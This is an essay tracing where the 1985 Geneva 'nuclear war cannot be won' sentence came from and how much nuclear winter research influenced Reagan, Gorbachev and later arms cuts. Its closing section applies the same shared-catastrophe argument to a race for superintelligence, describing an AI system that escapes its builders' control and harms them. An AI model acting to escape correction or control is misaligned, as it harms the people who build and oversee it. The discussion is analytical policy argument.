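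There are also good reasons to treat Gorbachev's answer with caution. He was speaking some 15 years after the events, and he was in New York partly to promote environmental causes. The question had already linked nuclear weapons with the environment, and his answer flattered him and his colleagues. He did not say when he had learned of the models, who "us" included, or which decision would have been different without them. He also mentioned other influences later in the same reply, when he explained that he came to care about the environment through the dust storms over the wheat fields of his childhood and the Chernobyl accident, which happened in April 1986, five months after Geneva.

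Frank von Hippel, who chaired the Federation of American Scientists in the 1980s, says in the Retro Report film that Gorbachev "certainly has testified" that nuclear winter increased his concern about nuclear war and the arms race. Von Hippel knew the Soviet scientists well, so his readiness to believe this is some evidence for it. But he is reporting Gorbachev's own testimony, which he doesn't independently confirm.

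## Where the 1985 Geneva sentence came from

At Geneva, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on a sentence that Reagan had apparently first used in a radio address on 17 April 1982, eighteen months before the TTAPS group announced its nuclear winter results. Reagan was trying to reassure Americans who feared that his administration thought it could win a nuclear war. Nuclear winter research may have stirred Gorbachev's conscience, but the sentence did not come from it.

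### The radio address

Reagan spoke from Camp David, the presidential retreat, on a Saturday (Reagan Library, 1982). He welcomed the concern of people who pointed to the horror of nuclear war. He said that those who had governed America throughout the nuclear age had had to recognise that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". He told those who protested against nuclear war, "I'm with you."

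Reagan presented this as something presidents had long known, and Eisenhower, at least, had known it. The view was less accepted in Reagan's own Pentagon, where a month earlier Weinberger had signed his guidance on prevailing in a long nuclear war.

Reagan spent much of the address arguing for more weapons. He said that a balance of power had prevented another world war for 37 years, and that the United States had upset it in the 1970s by holding back while the Soviet Union built up its forces. He warned that unless the United States modernised its forces, it would gradually lose the ability to deter the Soviets. A freeze on nuclear weapons would be fine if the two sides were equal, he said, but they were not. He also said that both sides had too many nuclear weapons, and hoped that their relationship might one day not depend on such weapons.

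These positions are consistent if nobody can win a nuclear war because the victim will retaliate. A country that has fallen behind can then keep nuclear war unwinnable by buying more missiles. Brezhnev's answer to *Pravda* six months earlier had also relied on retaliation, and neither man mentioned smoke.

The published text names no speechwriter, and it is unclear whether Reagan or an aide wrote the sentence, but the idea was probably Reagan's own. The historian Lawrence Wittner notes in Boston Review that Reagan had said much the same at a press conference on 31 March. Asked whether a nuclear war would be winnable, he replied, "I don't believe there could be any winners."

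### The nuclear freeze

The protesters Reagan had in mind were mostly supporters of the nuclear freeze. In April 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, had written a four-page proposal for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In *A Force to be Reckoned With*, Maar describes how the idea spread from small towns in Massachusetts to churches and Congress. Officials added to its support by talking openly about surviving a nuclear war, as Thomas K. Jones did with his advice about digging holes. In a *Newsweek* poll in March 1982, 60 per cent of respondents favoured a freeze, and a third thought the administration's policies were making nuclear war more likely.

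The address came one day before the start of Ground Zero Week, when people in 650 American communities held talks, vigils and film showings about nuclear war. On 16 April a White House aide, Red Cavaney, warned in a memo that the freeze was "rapidly gaining momentum" and might crowd out every public issue except jobs. He thought the administration could not completely neutralise the movement and should avoid deriding its supporters, whose beliefs might have deep moral roots. He proposed countering them through the media, with help from friendly think tanks.

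Reagan's address the next day closely fits this advice, since he shared the protesters' fear and rejected their remedy. A memo written only the day before is very unlikely to have produced the address, but Cavaney and whoever drafted it evidently had similar ideas. Within a week Reagan's national security adviser, William Clark, was calling the freeze possibly the most important national security challenge, and opportunity, facing the administration.

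The new tone annoyed some of Reagan's supporters. Terry Dolan, who ran a conservative campaign group, complained that the peace movement had co-opted the administration, rather than the reverse. He was exaggerating. Reagan kept lobbying Congress against a freeze after nearly a million people gathered in New York's Central Park in June to demand one, and in November he said that Soviet agents had instigated the movement.

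The sentence began as part of a political campaign, but Reagan could still have meant it. Hunt and Reynolds, in *Geneva, Reykjavik, Washington, and Moscow, 1985-1988*, write that he had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons since his days in Hollywood. In 1979 he visited the underground headquarters in Colorado from which the United States watched for missile attacks. The commanding general told him that a single large Soviet missile "would blow us away", and that he could give an American city at most ten to fifteen minutes' warning. Reagan was appalled that the country had spent so much and could not stop one missile. The visit probably did more than the freeze movement to convince him that a nuclear war could not be won, though the movement gave him a strong reason to say so in public.

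### Tokyo and the State of the Union

Some accounts date the first use later. The Stimson Center's *The Canonical Affirmation* (2019) places it in Reagan's speech to the Japanese parliament on 11 November 1983. Reagan had used the same sentence nineteen months earlier, except that he now said a nuclear war "can never be won".

The mistake matters because anyone who starts the story in November 1983 could easily suppose that scientists or film-makers had given Reagan the idea. The TTAPS group had presented its findings in Washington eleven days before the Tokyo speech. Nine days after the speech, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. Reagan had already seen the film and found it deeply depressing.

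Reagan used the sentence again in his State of the Union address on 25 January 1984, this time speaking directly to the people of the Soviet Union. He went further than he had in the radio address, telling them that the only value in having nuclear weapons was to make sure they were never used, and asking whether it would not be better to do away with them entirely. He was also running for re-election that year. Richard Wirthlin, who planned his campaign, recalled that public fear of nuclear war was "a huge vulnerability" for the president. The Democratic candidate, Walter Mondale, supported the freeze.

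Reagan was already in the habit of using the sentence by the time American and Soviet negotiators were meeting in Geneva in 1985. In an address that the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media reproduces, he introduced it with the words "I have said many times and will say again to you".

### A Soviet proposal and an American sentence

The Soviet side came up with the idea of putting something like it into a joint statement. Gorbachev wrote to Reagan on 12 September 1985 and suggested that they reach an understanding on the "inadmissibility of nuclear war". Shevardnadze raised this with George Shultz, the American secretary of state, over breakfast in New York on 25 October. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, an American record of the meeting, he proposed a joint statement on it, either on its own or as part of a longer document to close the summit,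 and promised that the Soviet embassy would send a draft.

Reagan replied on 31 October in *Letter From President Reagan to Soviet General Secretary Gorbachev*. He answered the Soviet proposal with his own sentence, which he said was "indeed my view", as he had repeatedly made clear. He told Gorbachev that Shultz would discuss the matter in Moscow the following week. He also asked for great care over the wording, because past vague or rhetorical language had raised expectations that the two countries could not meet.

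This letter is the best evidence of how the sentence reached Geneva. Hunt and Reynolds cite it when they say that the sentence was Reagan's formulation and that Gorbachev embraced it.

Reagan may have had a practical reason to prefer his own wording. If nuclear war was "inadmissible", the Soviets could argue that starting one was inadmissible too. They had already promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and Shevardnadze reminded Shultz of this at the same breakfast. The United States could not make that promise without giving up part of its plan for defending Western Europe. Reagan had used his own sentence for three years without changing that plan, so it was safer.

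Gorbachev had little reason to object. Brezhnev had said much the same in 1981, so Gorbachev conceded nothing by agreeing with Reagan. He could also use the sentence against the Americans if they kept planning to prevail in a nuclear war.

### Two days of argument

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva from 19 to 21 November 1985. Gorbachev wanted Reagan to reaffirm an arms treaty that the Senate had never ratified, and to return to a strict reading of the 1972 treaty on missile defences, which would in effect have ended SDI. The National Security Archive's *To the Geneva Summit* (2005) notes that he achieved neither. Reagan wanted to keep SDI and to talk about human rights and regional wars such as the one in Afghanistan. Each man thought he could persuade the other in person.

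The two sides arrived in Geneva without a draft of a final statement. Hunt and Reynolds blame infighting in Washington over SDI, which made the Soviets suspect that the Americans were not serious. Reagan told Gorbachev that he was partly to blame himself, because he disliked communiqués that officials had written before the leaders met. Both explanations could be true.

*Reagan-Gorbachev Meetings in Geneva* (Matlock, 1985) compiles the American records of nine conversations. Reagan and Gorbachev argued mainly about SDI. On the first afternoon Gorbachev said that if the United States built such a system, the Soviet Union would not reduce its strategic weapons and would find a simpler and more effective answer. Reagan promised that the United States would never use SDI to launch a first strike. The next day Gorbachev asked whether the Americans took him for an idiot.

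At the last formal session, on the afternoon of 20 November, Reagan and Gorbachev still had nothing to announce. Gorbachev said it would distort the truth to claim progress, according to the record in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Cold War* (1985). Shultz listed five ways to end the meeting, ranging from a full list of agreements to separate statements in separate places. Gorbachev did not insist on a joint document, but he thought a list of minor agreements would look odd and wanted something more substantial. The two leaders left the matter to their foreign ministers, whose officials had been working on possible wording since that morning.

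Agreement on the joint statement nearly collapsed after dinner. Shultz complained that Soviet officials were going back on settled points and tying a cultural agreement to one on air travel. He and Georgy Korniyenko, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, argued in front of the two leaders about this and about whether Pan Am could make money flying to Moscow. Gorbachev said he would rather have no document than "an anemic one". Both leaders told their officials to work through the night. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1985) also quotes Reagan's diary, where he wrote that by five in the morning the statement had "ended up the way we'd wanted it!"

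Rozanne Ridgway of the State Department and Aleksandr Bessmertnykh of the Soviet foreign ministry negotiated the final wording that night. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* says State Department historians found no formal record of their talks, so it is unclear exactly when the sentence was added or whether either negotiator tried to change it. The quarrel after dinner was about airlines and cultural exchanges, which suggests the sentence caused little trouble, as one would expect if Shultz and Shevardnadze had largely settled it beforehand.

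### No sign of nuclear winter

Nuclear winter does not appear in the American records of the last formal session or the closing dinner, the two conversations in which the leaders discussed the statement. It is also absent from the National Security Archive's summaries of six other conversations. The Office of the Historian's index to the official volume of documents on the summit has entries for nuclear testing and nuclear energy safety, but none for nuclear winter.

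A summary or an index can miss a passing remark, so this does not prove that neither man mentioned it. But it seems very unlikely that either relied on it. Both had brought it up in other conversations within the previous year and had an obvious opportunity to do so again.

At dinner on the first evening, Reagan told Gorbachev that if people learned that aliens were about to arrive on Halley's Comet and attack the Earth, the knowledge would unite all the peoples of the world. Scientists from both countries had been describing a more likely threat to everyone, nuclear winter, for two years.

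### Reading the text

The sentence is in the first section of the joint statement, under the heading "Security", in the text from the Reagan Library (1985). The paragraph makes three points:

1. The two sides agreed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought.
2. Any conflict between them could have "catastrophic consequences", so they stressed the importance of preventing any war between them, nuclear or conventional.
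3. They "will not seek to achieve military superiority".

The Geneva sentence combines a claim of fact with a rule. It gives no reason why nobody can win a nuclear war and does not define winning. It was therefore compatible with a policy like Weinberger's, which was to plan to prevail while denying that anyone could win.

If retaliation is what makes a nuclear war unwinnable, a government could make it winnable by finding a way to block the retaliation, as Gorbachev feared SDI would do for the United States. Blocking retaliation would not be enough if the smoke makes the war unwinnable. Because the Geneva sentence left out the reason, Reagan could sign it while supporting missile defence and Gorbachev could sign it while opposing missile defence.

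The statement applies the phrase "catastrophic consequences" to any conflict, including one without nuclear weapons, which suggests that it is not a reference to the climate. Gorbachev had already written in his first letter to Reagan, in March 1985, that a nuclear war would have catastrophic consequences for both sides. The statement's paragraph on environmental protection promises joint research but does not mention the joint study of nuclear winter that Congress wanted.

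The promise not to seek superiority deals most directly with future policy, and it is hard to reconcile with a strategy like Gray and Payne's. But the two governments did not define superiority or agree on how to measure it, so each could sign while believing that only the other was seeking it.

The paragraph does not limit how many nuclear weapons a country may own, where it may aim them, or whether it may plan or threaten to use them. A government that relies on deterrence can accept all of it, since such a government keeps its weapons to prevent a war and has to threaten retaliation to do so. Elsewhere in the statement, the two leaders called for early progress on halving their nuclear arms, "appropriately applied", but this was a goal for the negotiators rather than a limit.

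In his memoirs, Gorbachev called the statement a "truly historic document" and wrote that putting the sentence into practice made the arms race and the stockpiling of nuclear weapons meaningless. That is a reasonable argument for disarmament, but Reagan had not agreed to it by signing the statement. When they went home, Gorbachev emphasised the sentence and played down the quarrel over SDI. Reagan presented the summit as a success because he had not given up SDI.

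### Later uses

Reagan and Gorbachev repeated the sentence at their summits in Washington in December 1987 and Moscow in 1988. In the Moscow statement, which Alpha History reproduces in shortened form, they called it their "solemn conviction" and repeated their promise not to seek military superiority. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Text of the Joint USSR-USA Statement Following the Summit Meeting in Moscow* (1988) records that both governments asked the agency to circulate the statement to its members.

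Presidents Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed the 1985 sentence in June 2021, when they also met in Geneva, as the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung notes. They announced talks on strategic stability at the same time. On 3 January 2022 the leaders of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States issued a joint statement with the same sentence, which all five had never before endorsed together. In the same paragraph, they added that nuclear weapons, for as long as they exist, should serve to defend, to deter aggression and to prevent war. The 1985 text had not mentioned deterrence.

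Seven weeks later, Russia invaded Ukraine. Putin warned countries that might interfere of consequences they had never seen in their history, and put his nuclear forces on higher alert. The United States suspended the talks on strategic stability. Putin's threats went against the spirit of the January statement, and many people saw them as a betrayal of it, but they did not break its wording, because a government can threaten a nuclear war while agreeing that nobody should fight one. That November, Russia said it still stood by the statement.

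Two weeks later, G20 leaders meeting in Bali declared that "the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons is inadmissible". The declaration covers threats, which the Geneva sentence does not, and it uses the word "inadmissible", which Gorbachev had proposed in 1985 and Reagan had replaced. Russia, a G20 member, accepted the declaration but has made nuclear threats since.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. It had capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The 1985 sentence was never part of the treaty, so it did not expire with it. It is a political declaration with no end date, inspections or withdrawal procedure, and it lasts as long as governments choose to uphold it. Biden and Putin left out the accompanying promise not to seek military superiority when they repeated the sentence in 2021, as did the five leaders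 in 2022. That promise was the only part of the 1985 paragraph that related to how many weapons each side built.

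## Whether nuclear winter research changed decisions

The American and Soviet arsenals began to shrink in the late 1980s, and nuclear winter research sometimes gets part of the credit. Andy Revkin, a journalist who first wrote about the subject in 1985, said in a 2016 interview published by The World that it had given leaders another reason to avoid war, a kind of "mutually assured destruction plus". He added that the theory had more or less served its purpose before scientists lowered their estimates. Scouras and colleagues, however, call it speculative to say that the research was a major factor in ending the Cold War or shrinking the arsenals, and they found no definitive evidence that it significantly affected arms reductions.

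These claims are hard to compare because research can influence a government in several ways:

- It creates a belief that a leader did not hold before.
- It strengthens a belief that the leader already held, or makes him readier to act on it.
- It gives the government a public justification for a policy it chose for other reasons.
- It changes what the state does, such as which targets it picks, how many weapons it keeps or what it spends money on.

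Both governments clearly used nuclear winter to justify policies they had already chosen. The research probably strengthened Gorbachev's aversion to nuclear weapons. But there is almost no evidence that it gave either leader the idea that a nuclear war could not be won, and very little evidence that it changed what either state did with its weapons.

### Reagan's reasons

In December 1945, Reagan read a poem about the dangers of atomic weapons at a Hollywood dinner. Anderson and Anderson found no record of him talking about their immorality for the next 22 years, though he spoke of the danger in speeches in 1967 and 1976. They say he first publicly expressed a wish to eliminate nuclear weapons on 23 March 1982, while answering a last question from editors of the *New York Post*. By their count, he returned to the idea more than 150 times as president.

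The Andersons admired Reagan, and Martin Anderson had worked for him, so they may read too much into half a sentence from an interview. Even so, the interview's date is evidence against the view that the science persuaded Reagan. Crutzen and Birks published their article on smoke in June 1982, after both the interview and the radio address in which Reagan said the sentence he later repeated in Geneva.

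On 1 March 1982, three weeks before the *Post* interview, Reagan watched a rehearsal of a Soviet nuclear attack in the White House Situation Room. Thomas Reed, who was on the National Security Council staff, later described red dots covering a map of the United States in less than an hour. Officials also took Reagan through the American plan for striking back. Nobody can show that this caused what he said later that month, but it is a more likely cause than nuclear winter theory, which did not yet exist.

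The autumn of 1983 is harder to untangle. Relations were already very bad. As Burr recounts, the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner in September, and a false alarm had warned Soviet officers of an attack. Several more things then happened within about six weeks:

- On 10 October Reagan watched *The Day After* at Camp David, ahead of its broadcast.
- Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, briefed him on the complete war plan. He called it a "most sobering experience" in his diary.
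- On 31 October the TTAPS group announced its results.
- In early November NATO held Able Archer, an exercise that rehearsed the procedures for ordering nuclear strikes. Some Soviet officials may have feared that it was cover for a real attack, though historians disagree about how serious the alarm was.

In his memoirs, Reagan connected the film and the briefing, which he thought followed a similar sequence of events. He also wrote that people in the Pentagon who thought a nuclear war was winnable were "crazy". He also learned from Able Archer and the other scares that Soviet leaders might really expect an American attack. That lesson, which did not depend on nuclear winter research, was a reason to reassure the Soviet leaders, and in January 1984 he gave a noticeably more conciliatory speech on relations with Moscow.

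Knoblauch (2014), a historian who reviewed the literature on nuclear winter, points out that Sagan warned tens of millions of viewers about it on the discussion programme that ABC showed straight after *The Day After*. Any effect the film had on American opinion may therefore include some effect of the research. Reagan, however, had seen the film three weeks before the scientists announced anything.

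Protest probably mattered more than either. In *Global Effects of Nuclear Conflict*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Malhotra and Jaworek (2023) say that Sagan's publicity galvanised the freeze movement. The publicity may have kept the movement going, but it came 16 months after the huge rally in Central Park. In *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat*, the physicist von Hippel (2026) gives American and West European protesters a large share of the credit for the later cuts. He also credits Gorbachev, and Reagan for responding to the protesters. He does not mention nuclear winter, although he had earlier vouched on film for Gorbachev's statement that it influenced him. The omission proves little in a short article about treaties, but he evidently did not need the research to explain the cuts.

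Nuclear winter may still have made Reagan surer of his view, since he brought it up himself in 1985, but by then he also had other, more vivid reasons.

### Why Gorbachev acted

When Gorbachev agreed at Geneva that a nuclear war could not be won, he was expressing a view the Politburo had accepted since the 1970s, according to the historian Zubok in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*. The Soviet guidelines for the summit described agreement on this point as the most that Moscow could expect to get from Reagan. An American adviser who had worked on the approach to the talks was surprised by Gorbachev's agreement and took it for "a major reversal of Soviet policy".

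So the research did not create this belief either. But Brezhnev held the same belief and kept building missiles, while Gorbachev offered to get rid of them. The belief alone does not explain why Gorbachev acted on an idea that his predecessors had only repeated.

In an August 1994 interview with the Russian scientist Yuri Smirnov, which Zubok quotes, Gorbachev said that receiving the "nuclear button" had not been a dramatic moment for him because he already knew how much destructive power had accumulated, "And I knew the report on 'nuclear winter.'" This is slightly better evidence than his remark to Salon in 2000, because it came six years earlier and was about taking command of the arsenal rather than the environment. It also fits the British record of what he told Thatcher in 1984. Together, these accounts make it likely that the research was part of his thinking when he took office.

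His next remarks are a reason not to give it too much weight. He said the reformers he brought in to deal with nuclear issues already knew the figures and "the conclusions of the scientists", but that it was quite different when they had to sign the documents themselves. Some came to him in a state of shock. If Gorbachev remembered this correctly, knowing the science affected these men less than becoming responsible for the weapons did. Gorbachev once took part in a simulated attack and refused to order retaliation, saying he would not press the button even for training.

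Zubok puts most weight on Gorbachev's wish to reform the Soviet Union. The military consumed money and talent that Gorbachev wanted for the civilian economy, and he could not move them while the arms race continued. Before meeting Reagan at Reykjavik in October 1986, he warned colleagues that the Soviet Union would lose another round of the race "because we are at the limit of our capabilities". But Zubok finds that serious budget pressures came only by the end of 1988, after the main changes in policy, so economic necessity doesn't fully explain those changes. He thinks Gorbachev's ideals, which he calls messianic, were more decisive. Gorbachev had also spent most of his career on agriculture, so he had little personal stake in the missiles.

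Scientists did influence Gorbachev, though perhaps mainly through their arguments about SDI. Velikhov and Sagdeev, who had helped to publicise nuclear winter, also told him that the Soviet Union could defeat SDI with cheap countermeasures. Soviet designers put the cost at about a tenth of what the Americans would spend. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident, made a similar case in public in February 1987, comparing SDI to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. At the end of that month, Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to SDI as a condition of a treaty on medium-range missiles. The advice about countermeasures was directly relevant to that decision. Nuclear winter research supported his existing view that the arsenals were dangerously large, but did not indicate what he should offer the Americans next.

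The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 helps to explain why Gorbachev pressed so hard for nuclear disarmament afterwards. Shevardnadze later said that the accident "tore the blindfold from our eyes", and Zubok thinks it turned disarmament from a political calculation into a moral duty for the Soviet leadership. The accident came too late to explain the joint statement or Gorbachev's plan to abolish nuclear weapons, which he announced in January 1986.

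Chernobyl may also have prompted the closest thing to Sagan's argument in Gorbachev's recorded conversations. That summer he told former president Richard Nixon that a country could gain nothing from arming itself against a weaker rival, because the rival might set off all its weapons on its own territory. That would mean suicide for the weaker side and "a slow killing for the adversary". Gorbachev did not say whether fallout or smoke would do the killing, but so soon after Chernobyl had spread radioactive material across Europe, he was probably thinking of fallout. If so, he came to the idea that both sides would share the catastrophe through an accident he had to deal with himself, rather than through a climate model.

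### The cuts after 1986

Von Hippel puts the combined American and Soviet stockpile at about 60,000 warheads in 1986 and the Russian and American total at about 8,000 in 2018. Most of the reduction followed four agreements or exchanges of promises:

| Date | What the two sides agreed or did |
| --- | --- |
| 1987, INF Treaty | Eliminated land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, about 2,700 of them |
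| 1991, START | Limited each side to 6,000 strategic warheads; in 1985 the United States had about 12,000 and the Soviet Union 10,000 |
| 1991–92, parallel promises | Withdrew almost all American and many Soviet battlefield weapons from deployment |
| 2010, New START | Limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads |

The ideas behind the first two treaties are older than the TTAPS paper. Reagan proposed in November 1981 to cancel new American missiles in Europe if the Soviets dismantled theirs. In May 1982 he called for cutting strategic warheads by at least a third. President George H. W. Bush began the battlefield withdrawals because he worried about who would control the Soviet Union's weapons as it broke up.

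The documents on Gorbachev's abolition plan are a good test, because one would expect a government afraid of nuclear winter to propose complete abolition. The National Security Archive (2016) traced the plan to the spring of 1985, when Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, ordered a few officers to start drafting it. One of the generals involved recalled Akhromeyev's reasoning that the Americans would almost certainly refuse, which would be useful for propaganda, and that if they accepted, the Soviet Union would still have more tanks and troops. Gorbachev wanted to revive arms talks that had stalled after Geneva. By accepting a plan that his generals had written, he also made it difficult for them to oppose deep cuts.

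Reagan liked Gorbachev's proposal. He asked his advisers why they should wait until 2000, and wrote in his diary that it would be hard to explain turning it down. Weinberger thought Gorbachev was using it to try to kill SDI. Other officials worried about the allies and the cost of replacing nuclear weapons with conventional ones. None of these arguments concerned the climate.

At Reykjavik, Reagan and Gorbachev nearly agreed to abolish nuclear weapons, but they failed because Reagan would not confine SDI to the laboratory. Abolition would have ended the risk of a nuclear winter, but both men wanted it for other reasons.

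The INF and START treaties contain one phrase that might reflect the research, but diplomats were using similar words long before TTAPS. In the INF preamble, the two governments recognised that nuclear war "would have devastating consequences for all mankind". The START preamble has almost the same words, followed by the Geneva sentence. The research had added danger to all mankind to the older picture of two ruined countries, so the phrase could have come from it. But the preamble to the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty already referred to the devastation that a nuclear war would bring to all mankind.

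START's warhead limit does not suggest a climatic target either. The treaty allowed the two countries a total of 12,000 strategic warheads, six times the top of Sagan's threshold range. If the negotiators had been trying to make a nuclear winter impossible, it would be strange for them to stop there without discussing how much further they had to go.

In December 1984 the CIA and its partners predicted that little would come of nuclear winter research and that Moscow would keep opposing large cuts in its heavy missiles. Within two years Gorbachev was offering to halve them. The analysts were badly wrong about the direction of Soviet policy, but they may well have been right that the research would not change it.

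### War plans and missile defence

In January 1985 Gertler predicted that nuclear winter would "radically" affect targeting strategy and the theory of deterrence. He wanted the United States to avoid striking cities and forests and to use smaller weapons, and he wanted the president to know in advance how each strike might end up harming America.

The average yield of nuclear weapons fell and arsenals shrank, but Scouras and colleagues attribute these changes to more accurate missiles, arms control and the end of the Cold War. They conclude that no nuclear state appears to have altered its war plans because of nuclear winter. Malhotra and Jaworek, who reviewed declassified documents and consulted officials, also found no evident effect on plans for using nuclear weapons.

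War plans are highly secret, so someone could have removed a few targets to reduce the smoke without the public finding out. This seems unlikely for the United States in the mid-1980s, because the planners told congressional auditors that they did not count fire damage at all. Much less is known about Soviet planning.

SDI is easier to judge because Reagan announced it in March 1983, months before the TTAPS results came out. Time reconstructed how he decided on it. In late 1982, Robert McFarlane, the deputy national security adviser, was worried that the freeze movement was gaining support in Congress and that arms talks were making no progress. He thought research on defence would appeal to both parties. He found an ally in Admiral James Watkins, the head of the Navy, who made the case to Reagan over lunch on 11 February 1983. Reagan had long disliked relying on mutual destruction and took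 up the idea at once. He announced it the next month, before most of his government had heard of it.

If nuclear winter had changed the design later, the defence would have had to protect cities and let very few warheads through. The first system the Pentagon planned, in 1987, was meant to stop only part of a Soviet attack. It served the older purpose of strengthening deterrence, by ensuring that Soviet generals could not be confident of a successful first strike. Bush later let the programme fade, and President Donald Trump has since revived the idea as the Golden Dome.

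The research did affect which studies governments requested and funded. Congress demanded reports, and American agencies including the Defense Nuclear Agency paid for climate studies. According to Malhotra and Jaworek, NATO instead began to exclude work on the effects of nuclear war from its research funding, and supported conferences where critics such as Teller could speak. They count the annual meetings at Erice in Sicily among these, which is a little unfair, since Alexandrov presented the Soviet simulations there in both 1983 and 1984. Still, officials would have had little reason to discourage people from studying nuclear winter if they had thought it irrelevant to strategy.

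The research may have had more effect on policy outside the nuclear-armed countries. Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences in 2013 and 2014 on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons, which led to a treaty banning the weapons that came into force in 2021. Malhotra and Jaworek see this as building on the work that TTAPS began. Countries whose people would starve in a war between other countries have a reason to care about that work. But the conferences also dealt with burns, radiation and the lack of any adequate medical response. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty.

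### What historians disagree about

Lawrence Badash, who wrote the fullest history of the subject, *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009), concluded that the theory was plausible but had little effect on policy. He had argued in 2001 that the Reagan administration co-opted it to defend deterrence and the Strategic Defense Initiative.

In *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter*, Rubinson (2014) argues that historians had been too quick to dismiss nuclear winter as a political movement. He argues that it influenced the American debate over nuclear weapons despite the quarrels about the science, and that it also resonated in the Soviet Union. His evidence about the Soviet Union comes largely from private collections and concerns dissidents such as the Moscow Trust Group. By his account, Soviet authorities became alarmed when people used nuclear winter against Soviet as well as American policy, and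 it became a symbol of free speech.

Badash and Rubinson contradict each other less than they seem to, because Badash's main claim is about policy and Rubinson's is mostly about debate and protest. A theory can change what people argue about for years without changing policy. The two come closest to a real conflict over Gorbachev. Rubinson thinks Gorbachev listened to the research, and Knoblauch reads Rubinson's article as arguing that nuclear winter was one of the causes of the end of the Cold War. That claim goes well beyond the evidence. In the Salon interview that Rubinson cites, Gorbachev named no decision that the research had changed.

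The claim that dissidents used nuclear winter to put real pressure on the Soviet state also seems too strong. Knoblauch suggests that their efforts had some effect and mentions the 1985 Nobel Peace Prize, but that prize went to the physicians' organisation that Chazov helped lead, not to the dissidents. The authorities had been persecuting the dissidents since before the TTAPS study appeared.

In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway instead described a right-wing turn against science. In their account, committed anticommunists set up the George C. Marshall Institute to defend SDI and oppose the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that included Sagan and criticized the arms race. They saw the attacks on nuclear winter as part of a longer campaign that began with tobacco and continued with climate change.

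This explains some of the hostility Sagan met, but does not explain very well why policy stayed the same. Thompson and Schneider, whose criticism did the most damage, were not part of any such campaign. Weinberger accepted that a nuclear winter was possible and still kept his policy, an obstacle that better public understanding of the science would not have removed.

According to Knoblauch, the historian Wilfried Mausbach saw nuclear winter as a product of growing concern about the global environment, and as one of the few new things about the protests of the 1980s. If he is right, looking only at treaties and war plans may miss some of the idea's effects, since many people also learned from it that a war could damage the whole planet's climate.

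### Records that could settle it

Most of the evidence about the two leaders comes from public speeches, summaries of meetings and recollections from years later. Records from 1983 to 1986 could be much better evidence, especially notes of Velikhov briefing Gorbachev or of the Politburo discussing nuclear winter before it approved the abolition plan. Such notes may exist. Anatoly Chernyaev, who became Gorbachev's foreign policy assistant in February 1986, took notes at Politburo meetings, and the Gorbachev Foundation keeps them in its archive. Zubok used some of them, but reported that the recommendations of Velikhov's commission on a Soviet version of SDI were still unavailable. The National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019) gathers notes, protocols and diaries from the Politburo's sessions after the accident. Comparable papers from 1985 might show whether anyone brought up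 the climate when the leadership chose a policy.

The Reagan Library has a guide to its files on nuclear winter. A memo telling Reagan about the research would show only that he had heard of it. Stronger evidence would be an options paper in which officials recommended a lower cap on warheads or different targets because of the smoke, along with a record that he or Weinberger chose that option for that reason. On the Soviet side, General Staff studies that limited the size of a first strike to protect Soviet harvests would be equally strong evidence.

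## The shared-catastrophe argument applied to superintelligent AI

In the last few years, several researchers have argued that a race between states to build superintelligence could ruin the winner as well as the loser. Sagan had said the same about a first strike. Both are shared-catastrophe arguments, which claim that an act would ruin the actor along with the rival, however the rival responds. The damage would come from smoke in Sagan's version and from loss of control in the AI version, where people could no longer correct or stop an AI system whose aims differ from theirs.

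| Step | Race to superintelligence | Sagan's first strike |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The aim | Each state wants superintelligence first, in order to dominate its rivals | The attacker wants to disarm its enemy |
| What the aim takes | An extremely powerful system, built too fast for anyone to learn how to control it | Thousands of warheads, more than the climatic threshold |
| How the harm comes back | The uncontrolled system harms its builder as well as the rival | Winds carry the smoke to the attacker's country |
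| The conclusion | Finishing first is no victory | A successful first strike is suicide |

Both arguments depend heavily on the second step. Sagan thought that a strike small enough to spare the climate would be too small to disarm a superpower. Likewise, an AI system too weak to endanger the country that built it would probably be too weak to dominate anyone else.

### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman (2025) set out the argument in detail in *The Manhattan Trap*, a response to people who wanted the United States to race. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most mental work as well as the most capable people.

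Katzke and Futerman accept two assumptions that the case for racing needs, and ask what else follows from them. One is that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, which against a nuclear power means taking away its ability to retaliate. The other is that states understand this and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman do not try to predict whether superintelligence is coming or how hard it would be to control.

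If superintelligent AI would give a country a military advantage, losing control of it would be more harmful. An AI system that could defeat every army in the world could also defeat the army of the country that built it.

A decisive advantage probably requires AI to improve extremely fast, perhaps because AI systems take over the work of improving AI. If AI improved gradually, rivals could keep up, or see what was coming and attack in time. Such fast improvement also makes loss of control more likely, because methods that controlled one system might fail on a far stronger successor, and researchers would have very little time to find new ones. A race adds to the problem by giving each government a reason to move people and money from research on control to research on capability.

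The point about harm is close to true by definition, but the point about likelihood is less secure. Fast progress surely makes control harder, but nobody knows how much harder, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on the probability. Someone confident that engineers could control a superintelligence even in a hurry can accept the rest of the argument and still want to race.

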